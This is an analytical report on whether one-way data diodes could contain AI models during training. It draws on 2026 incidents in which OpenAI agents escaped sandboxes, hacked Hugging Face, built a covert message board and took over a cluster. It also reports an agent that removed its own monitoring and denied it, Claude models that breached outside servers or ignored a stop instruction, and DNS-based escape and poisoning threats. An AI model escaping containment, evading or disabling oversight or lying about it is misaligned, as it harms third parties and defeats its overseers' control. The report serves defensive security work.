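3. Have the testers send traffic of every kind they can think of, including name lookups that contain a unique code word.
4. Watch for the traffic at the sending end of the diode, and for the code word on a server outside that would receive the lookups.

Switching off the software restrictions is the important step, because if the cluster starts sending data out once its firewall is off, its isolation depends on software.

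The SL5 Standard requires repeated exfiltration tests but leaves the interval to each organisation. It would make sense to repeat them after any building work, repair or equipment change, because each could add a cable. The testers could include AI agents. OpenAI is already investing in using its own models to test its research boundaries continuously. But a failed attempt shows only that the testers' methods did not work, and a model in training may later find others.

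## Incidents and red-team tests of 2026

In 2026, AI models repeatedly reached the internet from test and training systems that their developers believed had no route to it. Because these cases come from AI training and evaluation, they test the design more directly than certificates or trials on mini PCs. None of the systems is known to have had a diode, so the effect of one must be inferred from how each model got out.

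### The package store and Hugging Face

The longest case began with a shared package store. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran its agents' code in sandboxes, many of which had no direct internet access. Agents could get software from the store, a self-hosted copy of the commercial package manager Artifactory, which could download packages from the internet. Some tasks also had a web cache, a separate service that gave them internet content under central controls.

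The incident began during training, two months before the breach became public. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach the internet through the package store, one of the few tools it had. It failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded. That same day, agents with access to the web cache used publicly available login tokens they had found to create a repository on Hugging Face.

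In late June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within a day or so, agents were online again through a different flaw. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. Between 10 and 13 July, they used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to run code on 41 of its dataset-processing workers, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

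The agents gained nothing from this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the answer they needed. They continued because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found the answer, but OpenAI's version did not check this.

Training needed the packages, but it probably didn't need a live connection to their sources. After the breach, OpenAI removed the package store from this research environment. It also paused runs that could execute code or use internet tools, and says it restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly". Other work took longer because staff had to examine each workload separately, and the company describes the wider security effort as costly and slow. The web cache is a harder case because some tasks did require browsing, but those tasks now use the offline web copy.

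An inbound diode would have removed both routes. Agents could still have taken over the package store, but it could not have sent anything out. The stolen logins would also have been useless. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, which could easily have been copied in through a diode, but nobody inside could have used the credentials to log in.

A diode would also have made the outcome depend less on people recognising what they saw. In late May, an internal team noticed agents with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach only on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. These mistakes were understandable because nobody had seen such behaviour before, but a link with no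 outward path would have been safe despite them.

The model mainly responsible for the July breach had trained while the store offered a way out. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings and that training reinforced this behaviour. The company thinks this may have contributed to the breach. If so, a developer who used a diode only for dangerous evaluations would install it too late, because the model could already have learned in training that looking for an exit is rewarded.

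### Two changes to the basic design

First, staff in the staging zone should run each new RL environment offline and confirm that every file it mentions is present before they sign it. Otherwise, a diode would create many more impossible tasks, because any task that refers to a file on the live internet would break. The agents behaved worst on tasks they could not solve. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the breach.

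The agents in May attacked the server that had rejected their requests. The working day described earlier left out this possibility, saying only that an agent that couldn't get a package either managed without it or failed the task. The mirror would need protection from the model even though it had no outside connection.

The second change concerns the cluster's location, because the design needs a site where adding a connection means running a cable through a wall. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, which ran on a public cloud service. They then created new entry points in the company's cloud network, potentially exposing some internal systems to internet traffic. In a cloud, an administrator can add a connection by issuing a command, so a model with an administrator's powers can too. A diode on one line into such a cluster would therefore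 give very little assurance that the cluster is isolated.

### Messages between agents

OpenAI intended most of its agents to work alone. On 12 May one of them left a note in the package store asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own, and the store became a message board. At first the agents could do this without hacking, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the store so that they could install software.

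Rebuilding the store in July erased the message board, but agents soon found another part of the store where they could leave messages. They used it to share credentials, divide up work and pass on discoveries from one test to the next. Responders had to disable 311 repositories to shut down this channel on 20 July. OpenAI believes the habit came from training in which models had permission to work together.

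A diode would not have stopped any of this, because the traffic never crossed the perimeter. The basic design also includes a shared service of the same kind, the package mirror. Cutting off the internet would have made the board less useful, since agents would have had no outside logins to share, but they could still have traded test answers. That matters because developers use test results to decide how dangerous a model is.

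Agents could also have damaged the cluster from within. In July, some of them tampered with the store so that it would supply their own software under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran that software. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found a signing key and other material that earlier agents had left in the store. They used these to regain administrator control, which led to the takeover of the research cluster. The two groups had no contact, but the second could use the first group's work because nobody had cleared the storage.

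The remedy has to be inside the perimeter. Staff could give each sandbox its own read-only copy of the packages it is likely to need and delete the sandbox's storage after each task, so that agents have no shared place to write. This would use more storage than a single mirror, and tasks that need unusual packages would fail more often.

### OPSWAT's claim about the breach

In *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, Dutta writes that a diode-based containment system would have "blocked it at every stage". Dutta is a product marketing manager at OPSWAT, which sells diodes, and the article recommends two of the company's products. This commercial interest is a good reason to check the claim against OpenAI's account of each stage.

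| Stage of the incident | Would an inbound diode at the cluster's edge have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages through the package store | No |
| Agents take control of the package store | No |
| Agents break out of a sandbox into the machine running it | No |
| Agents reach the internet | Yes, if no other connection crossed the perimeter |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes, because they could not have reached it |
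| Agents copy Hugging Face's private data | Yes, for the same reason |
| Agents take over an OpenAI research cluster | No |

The claim holds for everything that happened to Hugging Face, the part most people would want to prevent, but not for anything that happened inside OpenAI. Dutta's own comparison covers only three steps: leaving the sandbox, reaching protected source data and taking data out. It omits the message board and the attacks on OpenAI's systems, perhaps because its timeline ends on 28 July, about a month before OpenAI published its full report.

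For the first step, Dutta proposes a "fully islanded environment" with an internal package registry that receives approved software through a one-way diode. This is sound and close to the basic design, but most of the protection comes from removing every other connection. The diode then allows data to keep arriving.

The advice on protected source data is weaker. Dutta suggests keeping the authoritative copy in a separate zone and sending approved copies through a diode to the AI's environment. That would stop a model from altering the original, but not from reading any test answers in the copy. It also would not have helped Hugging Face much, because the company's business is to accept files from the public and serve them back. The agents got in partly by uploading a malicious dataset, which a diode pointing into Hugging Face would have let through.

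A buyer who relied on the article would also have to check which way each diode sends data. The article describes one of the two OPSWAT products as an outbound diode for critical infrastructure, which is the wrong direction for containing a model.

### The run of 20 September

Two months after the breach, a research model in training reached the internet even though OpenAI had reduced its models' access and added new layers of control. The model's task was to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). Its search tool returned nothing useful, and OpenAI's controls blocked its attempts to contact search engines directly. But the environment's name-lookup service was still forwarding queries to outside servers, and the model used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

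According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, the AI agent sent at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France. No one has reported any damage from them. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that staff received a highest-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first answer, and a reviewer acknowledged it within three more minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and someone stopped it by hand almost two and a half hours later.

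The monitoring therefore worked, and someone read the alert promptly, but the process for stopping the problem failed. This case suggests that the people on shift in the basic design also need a simple physical way to pause a run, such as cutting power to a group of servers, and that they should practise using it.

An egress bandwidth limit would not have helped. If each query took up 100 bytes, all 20 would have passed through a 10 kbit/s link in 1.6 seconds.

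Training needed a name-lookup service so that programs could find other machines in the same cluster, but it had no evident need for one that would forward any query to the internet. Diario TI reports that OpenAI fixed this by restricting lookups to approved names and request types and adding blocks in two independent layers. The company also decided not to resume training that model.

The same configuration error would have been harmless if an inbound diode had been the only link. But someone might leave name lookup running over a separate cable because so much software stops working without it. The code-word test proposed for the basic design would very probably have exposed the September fault before training started.

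### Tests that their designers meant to isolate

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran hacking exercises in which OpenAI's models had to find hidden information in a simulated network. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the environment and they did. OpenAI (2026) reports that the made-up name of the target in one exercise happened to match a real website. The model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and then used credentials it found there to operate the site.

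The model exploited a basic weakness in the website and did not break out of any containment. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests and added safeguards. As of 4 August, when OpenAI published its account, Irregular's investigation had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

Anthropic had similar trouble. In late July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Clubic reports that Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, which suggests the company thinks it can run them without that access, at least for now.

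Irregular's exercises were designed to run without the internet. A one-way link around the test machines would have removed the connection, so the models could not have reached an outside system even if a target's name happened to match one. These cases are in some ways better evidence for hardware isolation than the Hugging Face breach, because the models didn't need to find an unknown flaw and even an ordinary model could have done the same. Configuration errors are also common, and a diode reduces that risk because it has few settings.

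A diode would complicate outside testing, however. If the model runs on the developer's servers and the exercise runs on the tester's, the two must exchange messages throughout the test, which a diode between them would prevent. The developer would have to put both inside the same perimeter, either by letting the tester bring the exercise in or by giving the tester a copy of the weights. Both options are harder than letting the tester call the model over the internet.

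### The UK test with internet access

In a similar case, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began a test on 25 July in which it asked models to break into three connected simulated networks. In this case, the institute deliberately gave the models live internet access so that they could download tools and work more like a real attacker. It also disabled the filters that normally stop a model from helping with cyberattacks.

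The models had permission to attack only the simulated networks. UK AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond this, and OpenAI says two of them involved its GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest involved models from another laboratory. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that the other laboratory's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server inside the test reachable from the internet. The server held code for attacking the simulated network, but the setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

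UK AISI spotted unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It thinks one possible cause is that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet.

A diode would not have solved the problem here, because it would have removed the internet access that the test was meant to include. UK AISI could have supplied a stock of tools through an inbound diode, but it would then have learned less about what a model does with the real internet. A tester who needs that information has to rely on clear instructions, narrow permissions and close monitoring. A developer can keep such tests away from the training cluster, so that an internet connection opened for one experiment doesn't expose the other work there.

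### OpenAI's red-team exercise

After the September breakout, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences to find weaknesses. It published an account of this red-team exercise on 23 October. Its most capable hacking models worked on isolated copies of the company's infrastructure, with access to the code and configuration details. According to Diario TI, their goals included reaching an outside server and crossing security boundaries within the network. OpenAI also wanted to know whether agents on separate tasks could communicate.

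The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They exploited previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services.

Business Standard reported that the agents found flaws in almost every connection kept for metrics, logging and authentication, which is the most relevant result for diodes. OpenAI considers some of these connections necessary for running and monitoring its experiments. The basic diode design does without them, so this result is the strongest evidence from AI training that the design might be worth the extra trouble. OpenAI has not said how many services it tested or how much data an agent could have sent through each.

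An inbound diode would not have stopped the other successes. In one of them, Engadget reports, agents on separate tasks signalled to each other through the memory of a shared processor, without using a network. OpenAI responded by adding checks for collaboration to its monitoring. A firmer solution would be to avoid running two isolated tasks on the same processor, though this would waste some computing power.

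The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let an attacker run code on a machine by sending it malicious data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that Brotli's developers had fixed the fault in the source code in February, without knowing that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The signature check behind the diode would protect the cluster from an unsigned malicious file. The scanners in the staging zone lack this protection because they must unpack files to inspect them, so they should be machines that staff can erase and rebuild often.

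OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing from its monitors. This does not rule out a hidden route that is difficult to exploit, or an easy one that is visible to the monitors. The September run was visible within minutes and still continued for more than two hours.

The reassurance also holds only if the monitors keep working. Clubic reports that in early October two OpenAI agents weakened their monitoring while doing internal programming work. One turned off alerts to the security team, and the other removed its own monitoring software and then denied it. OpenAI concluded that both had taken ordinary coding instructions as permission. A developer who lets agents write code in the staging zone, on the outer side of the diode, would risk the same kind of mistake, though neither OpenAI agent was trying to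 escape from a training cluster.

All of these results come from OpenAI's report on itself. The company chose the targets, ran the agents, judged the results and decided that it could resume training on 1 October. It also had a strong commercial interest in resuming. Its admission that nearly every remaining service had flaws is more credible than its reassurance because it is embarrassing.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research conducted a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. According to The Straits Times, they reported several new vulnerabilities on 22 October, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

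## What one-way hardware cannot guarantee against a model that finds exploits

A working inbound diode guarantees that nothing inside the cluster can send data back along that link. Containing a model also requires that the diode be the only data link across the perimeter, that the data it lets in be safe, and that the people who work with the model make sound decisions about what leaves. A model that is good at finding exploits can look for weaknesses in everything around the diode, even though it can't reverse the diode itself.

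Some of the evidence on these weaknesses comes from AI companies' training and test systems, though no public record shows that any of these systems has a diode. The rest comes from security standards and from reasoning about how an isolated cluster would work.

### Other paths across the boundary

A cluster can pass its first inspection and gain a second connection a month later. A vendor may switch on a remote-management port, a technician may plug in a laptop that also has a mobile connection, or someone replacing a failed switch may put a cable in the wrong socket. Thiergart and colleagues quote a NIST list of places where malicious code can enter a system, which includes remote access servers, notebook computers and portable storage. Data can also leave through all of these.

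A live two-way connection that bypasses the diode would let the model work on outside systems at network speed. A laptop or drive gives it less, because files leave only when someone carries the device out, and they do harm only if another machine opens or runs them.

A connection that bypasses the diode needn't last long for a model to find it. After OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July, its agents took about a day to find another way onto the internet. Story and den Besten's test bench had ordinary cables as well as the diode, and software settings determined which connection a transfer used. The researchers watched the activity lights on the diode's converters to confirm that data was taking the right route. On a machine wired like that, a model that controlled the settings could use another cable without having to plug anything in.

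Repairs are a likely source of new paths. Suppose technicians make 500 repairs a year and one in 1,000 leaves an unintended two-way connection behind. The chance of at least one such connection in a year is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If staff test for leaks once a month, a stray connection lasts about two weeks on average before they find it. OpenAI's agents needed far less time than that in July, which is a good reason to test after every repair.

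Staff can also reduce accidental connections by blocking unused sockets, giving the inner network connectors that don't fit the office equipment, and keeping a set of laptops and test instruments that never leaves the perimeter. These measures work well against accidents but less well against an employee who adds a connection on purpose. Two-person rules help against deliberate connections unless the two people collude, so the NIST guidance in the SL5 Standard suggests rotating these duties.

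### Signals that need no cable

Machines that share hardware or are close together can sometimes exchange signals without a network connection. The main defences are shielding, filtered power supplies and separate machines for work that must stay isolated. The SL5 Standard requires shielding and power conditioning. It leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how thoroughly sites must separate their power, cooling and fire suppression.

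The main containment concern is any internet-connected machine near the cluster. The diode's sending machine is one example, because a developer might put both ends of the link in the same rack. Optical fibre can run for kilometres, so the staging zone could instead be in another building.

The remaining risk seems small compared with the risk of a forgotten cable. When OpenAI tested hidden channels between agents, most were slow and hard for the models to use, and in most tests the researchers had told the agents which channel to use or given them a protocol. A signal to the outside would also need a receiver that could decode it. A short message might still get through, so the capacity sum should include these channels.

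### Hostile data coming in

A diode restricts the direction of data but not its content. Thiergart and colleagues distinguish attacks that take effect during training from those that take effect when a model is in use. Poisoned training data can make a model behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input. A web page with instructions addressed to AI agents works later, when an agent reads it. Either could cross the diode in an ordinary batch of documents.

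*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, warns that someone with enough access to a hosted AI service could tamper with training data or plant triggers without immediate detection. A cluster that imports the open web is easier to reach in one respect, because an attacker only has to publish a page that the staging zone will collect.

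An attacker who plants a trigger in the model doesn't need a reply from inside the isolated network. They can wait for the developer to release the model and then use the trigger in public.

The offline web copy might also describe flaws in the cluster's software that staff haven't fixed yet, which the model could use for its own purposes. Installing each day's patches before loading that day's web pages would reduce this risk. An outsider could also send the model instructions, although the model couldn't answer.

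The usual defence is screening, but Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection of such content an open research problem. Review capacity also limits screening. In the basic design, the scanner flags one document in 10,000, which gives five people a full day's work. If a more sensitive scanner flagged one in 100, the work would require about 500 people. The SL5 Standard suggests stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data, but most of what enters a training cluster is training data.

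A developer could also import less, or hold new pages in the staging zone for a few weeks to give other people time to discover attacks in them. The delay would make the offline web copy less current, and it would not catch a poisoned document that nobody recognises.

### The machines at either end of the diode

Hacking the software around a diode can't reverse it, but that software still affects what the cluster receives.

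An outsider who took over the sending machine could transmit anything. The signature check should reject data that staff hadn't approved, but the check is also a program and may have bugs that an attacker could exploit. Story and den Besten note that defences such as code signing and sandboxes make attacks harder without ruling them out. An attacker who got past the check would receive nothing back to show whether the malicious code had run.

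A model that took over the receiving machine couldn't send anything out, but it could discard a security patch or the hourly list of staff who have left. The sender would never find out, and the receiver's screen might show that everything had arrived.

To check that the data arrived unchanged, staff outside can print a single checksum covering everything they sent that day, and someone inside can compare it with the checksum of what reached the cluster's storage. A common type of checksum is only 64 characters long, so the comparison takes a minute. The check fails if the model also controls the machine that computes the second checksum, which should therefore be used for nothing else. Staff could also rebuild the receiver from read-only media every night to remove anything the model had installed there.

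So much data comes in that developers may want AI models to help review it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that outside data may contain inputs meant to compromise AI code reviewers. A copy of the model in training would be a particularly bad reviewer, because it would sit outside the diode, possibly with internet access, and choose what the copy inside receives. An older, weaker model would be safer but would miss more, so people should still approve all code and patches.

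### Attacks inside the perimeter

A diode at the perimeter does not protect the machines inside from one another. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which compares two of the year's incidents, summarises Hugging Face's report that the agents behind the July breach collected credentials and moved between its internal clusters. A model in training could do the same without first breaking in from outside, as those agents had to, because its sandbox is already inside the perimeter.

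The TrojAI report describes a similar weakness in hosted AI services. Researchers exploited insecure defaults and misconfigured registries of packaged software to take over shared infrastructure and move around a system used by many customers. The report adds that running a model on-premises doesn't guarantee security. This evidence comes from cloud services, but the many jobs on a large training cluster also share infrastructure.

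The most valuable target inside the isolated network may be the scoring program, because its output determines how training changes the weights. If a model altered its own score, training would reinforce the tampering. Repairing the scoring program would not undo this, because the weights would already have changed. Staff would have to return to a checkpoint from before the tampering, and they would need reliable logs to identify it.

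A tamper-evident log can protect entries that already exist. Let mₙ be the nth entry and H a hash function. The log stores with each entry a hash that also covers the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, mₙ)

Changing an old log entry changes its hash and every hash after it. If someone writes the latest hash on paper each evening, nobody can later rewrite that day's log without leaving a mismatch. But a machine under the model's control could write false entries in the first place, and the hashes would still match.

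Logs should come from machines that the model doesn't control. A second diode inside the cluster could carry them to a separate store. A model might still attack the store with a malicious log entry, but it would get no reply and couldn't read the store's contents. The scoring program could also run on a separate machine that receives only the finished answer from each task.

The SL5 Standard extends its rule about signed code to accelerators, which should reject altered firmware even if an attacker fully controls the host computer. However, Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine individually permitted operations to leak data, and that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

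Agents could also cooperate with one another. Engadget reports that OpenAI now lets agents communicate only with authorised agents and monitors them for signs of collaboration. Both controls could fail if a model took over the machines that run them.

Researchers still have much to do on attacks of this kind. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank work on AI security. Better threat models for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure came fifth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's contributors have a commercial interest in the field's priorities because they work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies. But OpenAI's experience in July supports this priority.

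### The people who read the outputs

Researchers have to read some of a model's output to tell whether training is working, and a diode can't prevent the model from influencing them. The model might persuade someone to approve an unusual package, dismiss an alarm or temporarily connect a machine to fix a problem. If it succeeded, an authorised person would open the path and might see no reason to report it.

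It is hard to say how likely this is, but staff have good reason not to rely on a model's account of itself. An OpenAI agent removed its own monitoring software and denied doing so.

People may also carry the model's work out for good reasons. A researcher who retypes 40 lines of its code on an office computer takes out perhaps 1.5 kB of text that the model chose. This matters more in a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, which is the case the SL5 Standard is mainly meant for. There, the model's code and experimental designs are the product, so people will want to use them elsewhere.

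The standard's personnel rules do little to prevent honest mistakes. They sort staff into five tiers by access and call for new background checks every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. The two highest tiers also require interviews with the employee and with references. These checks might reveal someone who is disloyal or open to blackmail, but a loyal engineer can still wrongly trust a model, especially one that has given good advice for months.

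A more useful safeguard would be to keep the people who read the model's outputs from deciding on changes to the boundary. A researcher who wanted a change could write a short request in their own words, and two people who had not read the model's argument would decide on it the next day. A developer could also rule that nothing a model writes counts as a reason to add a connection. Staff needn't read free text where a number or graph is enough.

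Some influence will remain, because the research is useful only if someone acts on the results. The approvers may also come to trust a colleague whose requests are always reasonable.

### What leaves with the released weights

When a developer releases a model, its weights leave the isolated network with everything the model learned in training, including any hidden behaviour. The developer may then let the model use the internet, which the diode prevented during training.

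*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for a model that has learned a subtly wrong version of its developer's goals, passes its tests, and acts on the wrong goals only after release. The survey concludes that no evaluation before release can detect such a model. That is true by definition, because a model that failed its evaluation wouldn't count as an agentic insider threat. The conclusion therefore doesn't show that evaluations are useless against hidden goals in general.

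Ordinary tests have limits, however. If testers see no bad behaviour in n independent trials, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. After a million clean trials, that bound is three in a million, so a model given 100 million tasks a day could still misbehave up to 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but an attacker's trigger phrase may never come up in testing, and a capable model might recognise an offline copy of the web by its gaps and old pages.

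For dormant backdoors, the survey recommends adversarial training, which exposes a model to hostile inputs, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies its internal computations. Interpretability looks particularly useful because it doesn't depend on the model misbehaving during a test. But neither method can yet guarantee that a large model has no hidden behaviour.

A developer can also release a model gradually, starting with a few users and limited tools. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can withdraw the model when something goes wrong, which is impossible once the weights are public. Some models never need to be released. OpenAI (2026) said the research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face breach was never meant for public release. The company said it had since deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

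### Is isolation pointless?

One could argue that isolating a very capable model achieves little when so many gaps remain. Noam Brown of OpenAI has claimed that even air-gapped computers can communicate if a sufficiently capable and determined model is involved. He was referring to mostly academic studies of two isolated computers placed side by side.

Those studies show that an air gap can leak. But the known channel is very slow and needs a cooperating machine close by, so they don't show that an air gap is no better than a firewall.

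Another sceptic, an OpenAI security engineer, wrote in September that nearly every one of his posts drew five to ten comments criticising the company's sandboxes or telling it to unplug its models. He thought this showed how little the public understood about the conditions in which laboratories train and evaluate models. He may be right, but he is arguing that isolation is difficult, which doesn't show that it fails.

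In July, a single previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's package proxy was enough to let the company's models reach the internet. Once they controlled the proxy, they could try an attack on an outside system, see what happened and try again.

Behind an inbound diode, the same flaw would give the model a proxy that couldn't send anything out. To affect the outside world, the model would also need a stray cable, a physical signal that someone could receive, or a person to carry something across, and the flaw in the proxy wouldn't provide any of these.

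At 50 milliseconds per exchange, a model with a live connection could make 10,000 attempts in about eight minutes. A model that depended on a person to relay one message a day would need 27 years to make as many. Few break-ins would be practical at that rate, though a single message could still do harm.

| Harm | After one flaw in a firewall | After the same flaw behind an inbound diode | What the diode changes |
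|---|---|---|---|
| The model breaks into outside systems during training | Possible within minutes | No network path | Prevents it |
| Someone copies the weights over the network | Possible in hours on a fast link | No network path, though a person could still take a drive | Prevents network theft |
| An outsider controls malicious code inside the cluster in real time | Possible | The code may run but can't report back | Prevents live control |
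| The model gets a short message out | Immediate | Possible through staff or physical signals | Delays it and makes it less likely |
| Harmful code written by the model runs outside | Immediate | Only if someone carries it out and runs it | Delays it and adds a chance to catch it |
| Hidden behaviour reaches the public | At release, or earlier if the weights leak | At release | Delays it at most |
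| The model alters its scores or logs | Possible | Possible | Nothing |
| Poisoned data changes the model | Possible | Possible | Nothing |

The diode prevents the first three harms only while it is the only data link across the perimeter. This condition is demanding, but it doesn't get harder to meet as models get better at hacking. A more capable model will find more flaws in a firewall, but its skill with software won't make a technician more likely to connect a cable in the wrong place. However, a more capable model may also be better at persuading the people who handle approvals, so developers should expect to spend more effort on approvals as their models improve.

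Delay is useful if the developer's staff use it to find a hidden behaviour before release, or to decide not to release the model. If they release it on the original schedule without further checks, the public will face the same hidden behaviour as without the diode.

Isolation would also stop training from rewarding a model for getting onto the internet. Training could still reward exploits inside the cluster, so this benefit depends on protecting the scoring program.

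A better argument against diodes is that they could make people careless. Staff who believe that nothing can get out may postpone patches or pay less attention to alarms, and a model could then do more damage inside. Regular testing would help prevent this. OpenAI said in a statement in ETV Bharat that red-teaming with a large amount of computing power is now part of its safety cases, the arguments it uses to decide whether training can proceed securely. Some of its tests of internet access began with an agent that had already left its sandbox, evaded monitoring and taken full control of a server. The leak tests in the basic design start from a similar point, because the diode is there in case all the software inside fails.

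## Operating experience and cost

Nuclear plants and classified networks have used one-way hardware links for many years. AI laboratories have far less experience with isolation. OpenAI's policy of training its frontier models entirely offline dates only from the autumn of 2026, and the company relies on software to keep them offline.

### Nuclear plants

In January 2003, the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall, and it disabled a display of safety readings for nearly five hours. The reactor was already offline.

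The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a cybersecurity rule for power reactors in 2009. It requires operators to protect the digital systems that serve safety, security and emergency preparedness, but it doesn't prescribe a device. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71, first issued in 2010, describes one acceptable way to satisfy the rule, which includes one-way links. The guide sorts a plant's systems into five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and puts safety and security systems at Level 4. Data may flow only from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, and a machine at a lower level may not open a connection to a higher one, restrictions that an outbound diode enforces well.

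Operators of about 100 US nuclear reactors committed to isolating their most important systems by the end of 2012, using either one-way devices or air gaps. Their commitment shows that a whole industry can operate with this kind of separation, but not how many plants chose diodes.

Slammer also shows why a diode's direction matters. The entire worm fitted in one UDP packet of about 400 bytes and needed no reply. An outbound diode would have kept it out of the plant, but an inbound diode on a training cluster would let the same packet through, and only the receiving software could stop it.

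### Classified networks

Military and intelligence agencies use diodes in the inbound arrangement that a training cluster would need. Some governments set rules for the diodes. Australia's Information Security Manual, for instance, calls for a high-assurance evaluation of any diode between a public network and a secret or top secret one. Governments don't usually say how many diodes they run, so there is no adoption figure to compare with the nuclear one.

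The best-known failures on these networks involved people carrying removable media. In 2008 an infected USB drive brought malware onto classified US military networks, as William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed two years later. The clean-up reportedly took more than a year. An organisation with an inbound diode can ban most incoming drives without stopping work, but the diode can't replace the drives used to carry files out.

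Some evidence about daily routine also comes from classified work, where staff work in secured rooms and leave their phones outside. Software teams often write code on an unclassified network and send it up to the classified one. If the program fails there, the developers can't simply copy the error messages back down, so they may have to wait for a cleared colleague to describe the fault. A researcher in a city office would have the same problem with a training cluster behind an inbound diode.

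### What carries over to AI training

The hardware carries over best, and the procedures for inspecting cables, controlling drives and escorting visitors should carry over fairly well too.

The main difference between nuclear plants and frontier laboratories is how often their systems change. A US reactor typically refuels every 18 to 24 months, and operators save much of their major work for those shutdowns. The NRC requires them to evaluate changes to protected digital systems before making them, which is reasonable for a control system that may run for decades. Researchers in a frontier laboratory change training code and RL environments every day, so a comparable evaluation of each change would either stop the research or become a formality. RAND's diode-based design avoids this problem only by requiring fixed software.

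The web pages, code and software packages that a training cluster imports are also much harder to screen than the readings a plant sends out through its diode, which have a fixed format that a simple program can check.

Nuclear plants also avoid the most awkward part of containing a model, which is that researchers would have to work inside the perimeter. A plant's data flows outwards, so specialists can monitor the reactor from anywhere. Classified networks are a closer match, although most of their users read and analyse information rather than run thousands of experiments on a model that may be trying to escape.

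### OpenAI's offline training policy

OpenAI announced on 23 October 2026 that it would train frontier models without live internet access. It had resumed training on 1 October, using an offline copy of the web instead of real websites. Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet To Prevent Rogue Agents* quotes the policy's aim, that the company "must always be able to prevent" a frontier model from getting unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet.

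The policy has no end date. OpenAI says it will keep training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget notes that the company didn't say what those safeguards would be. On 18 November, OpenAI repeated that it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. It said it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment after the model has passed its tests and gained wider access.

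OpenAI enforces this isolation with software. After the July breach, it kept some outside connections for running and monitoring its experiments. Its own agents later found flaws in them, which led it to patch software and tighten its network restrictions. Its researchers still run experiments remotely, sending instructions to the cluster and receiving results, so data must cross the cluster's boundary in both directions. They presumably connect through the company's internal network, in which case a model that took over a researcher's computer might find another way out.

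An inbound diode would let researchers' instructions reach the cluster but block the results from coming back. Replacing OpenAI's software perimeter with a diode would therefore mean changing where its researchers work, even though everything the models need is already inside.

### What Anthropic restricted in October

Anthropic published a report on 9 October about what its models had done on real websites. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, one model encountered an error in a scientific tool hosted by a university, found a flaw in a script and used it to run commands on the server. Another submitted an online form despite being told to stop before submitting it. A third sent the police a tip containing invented information, but a spam filter caught it.

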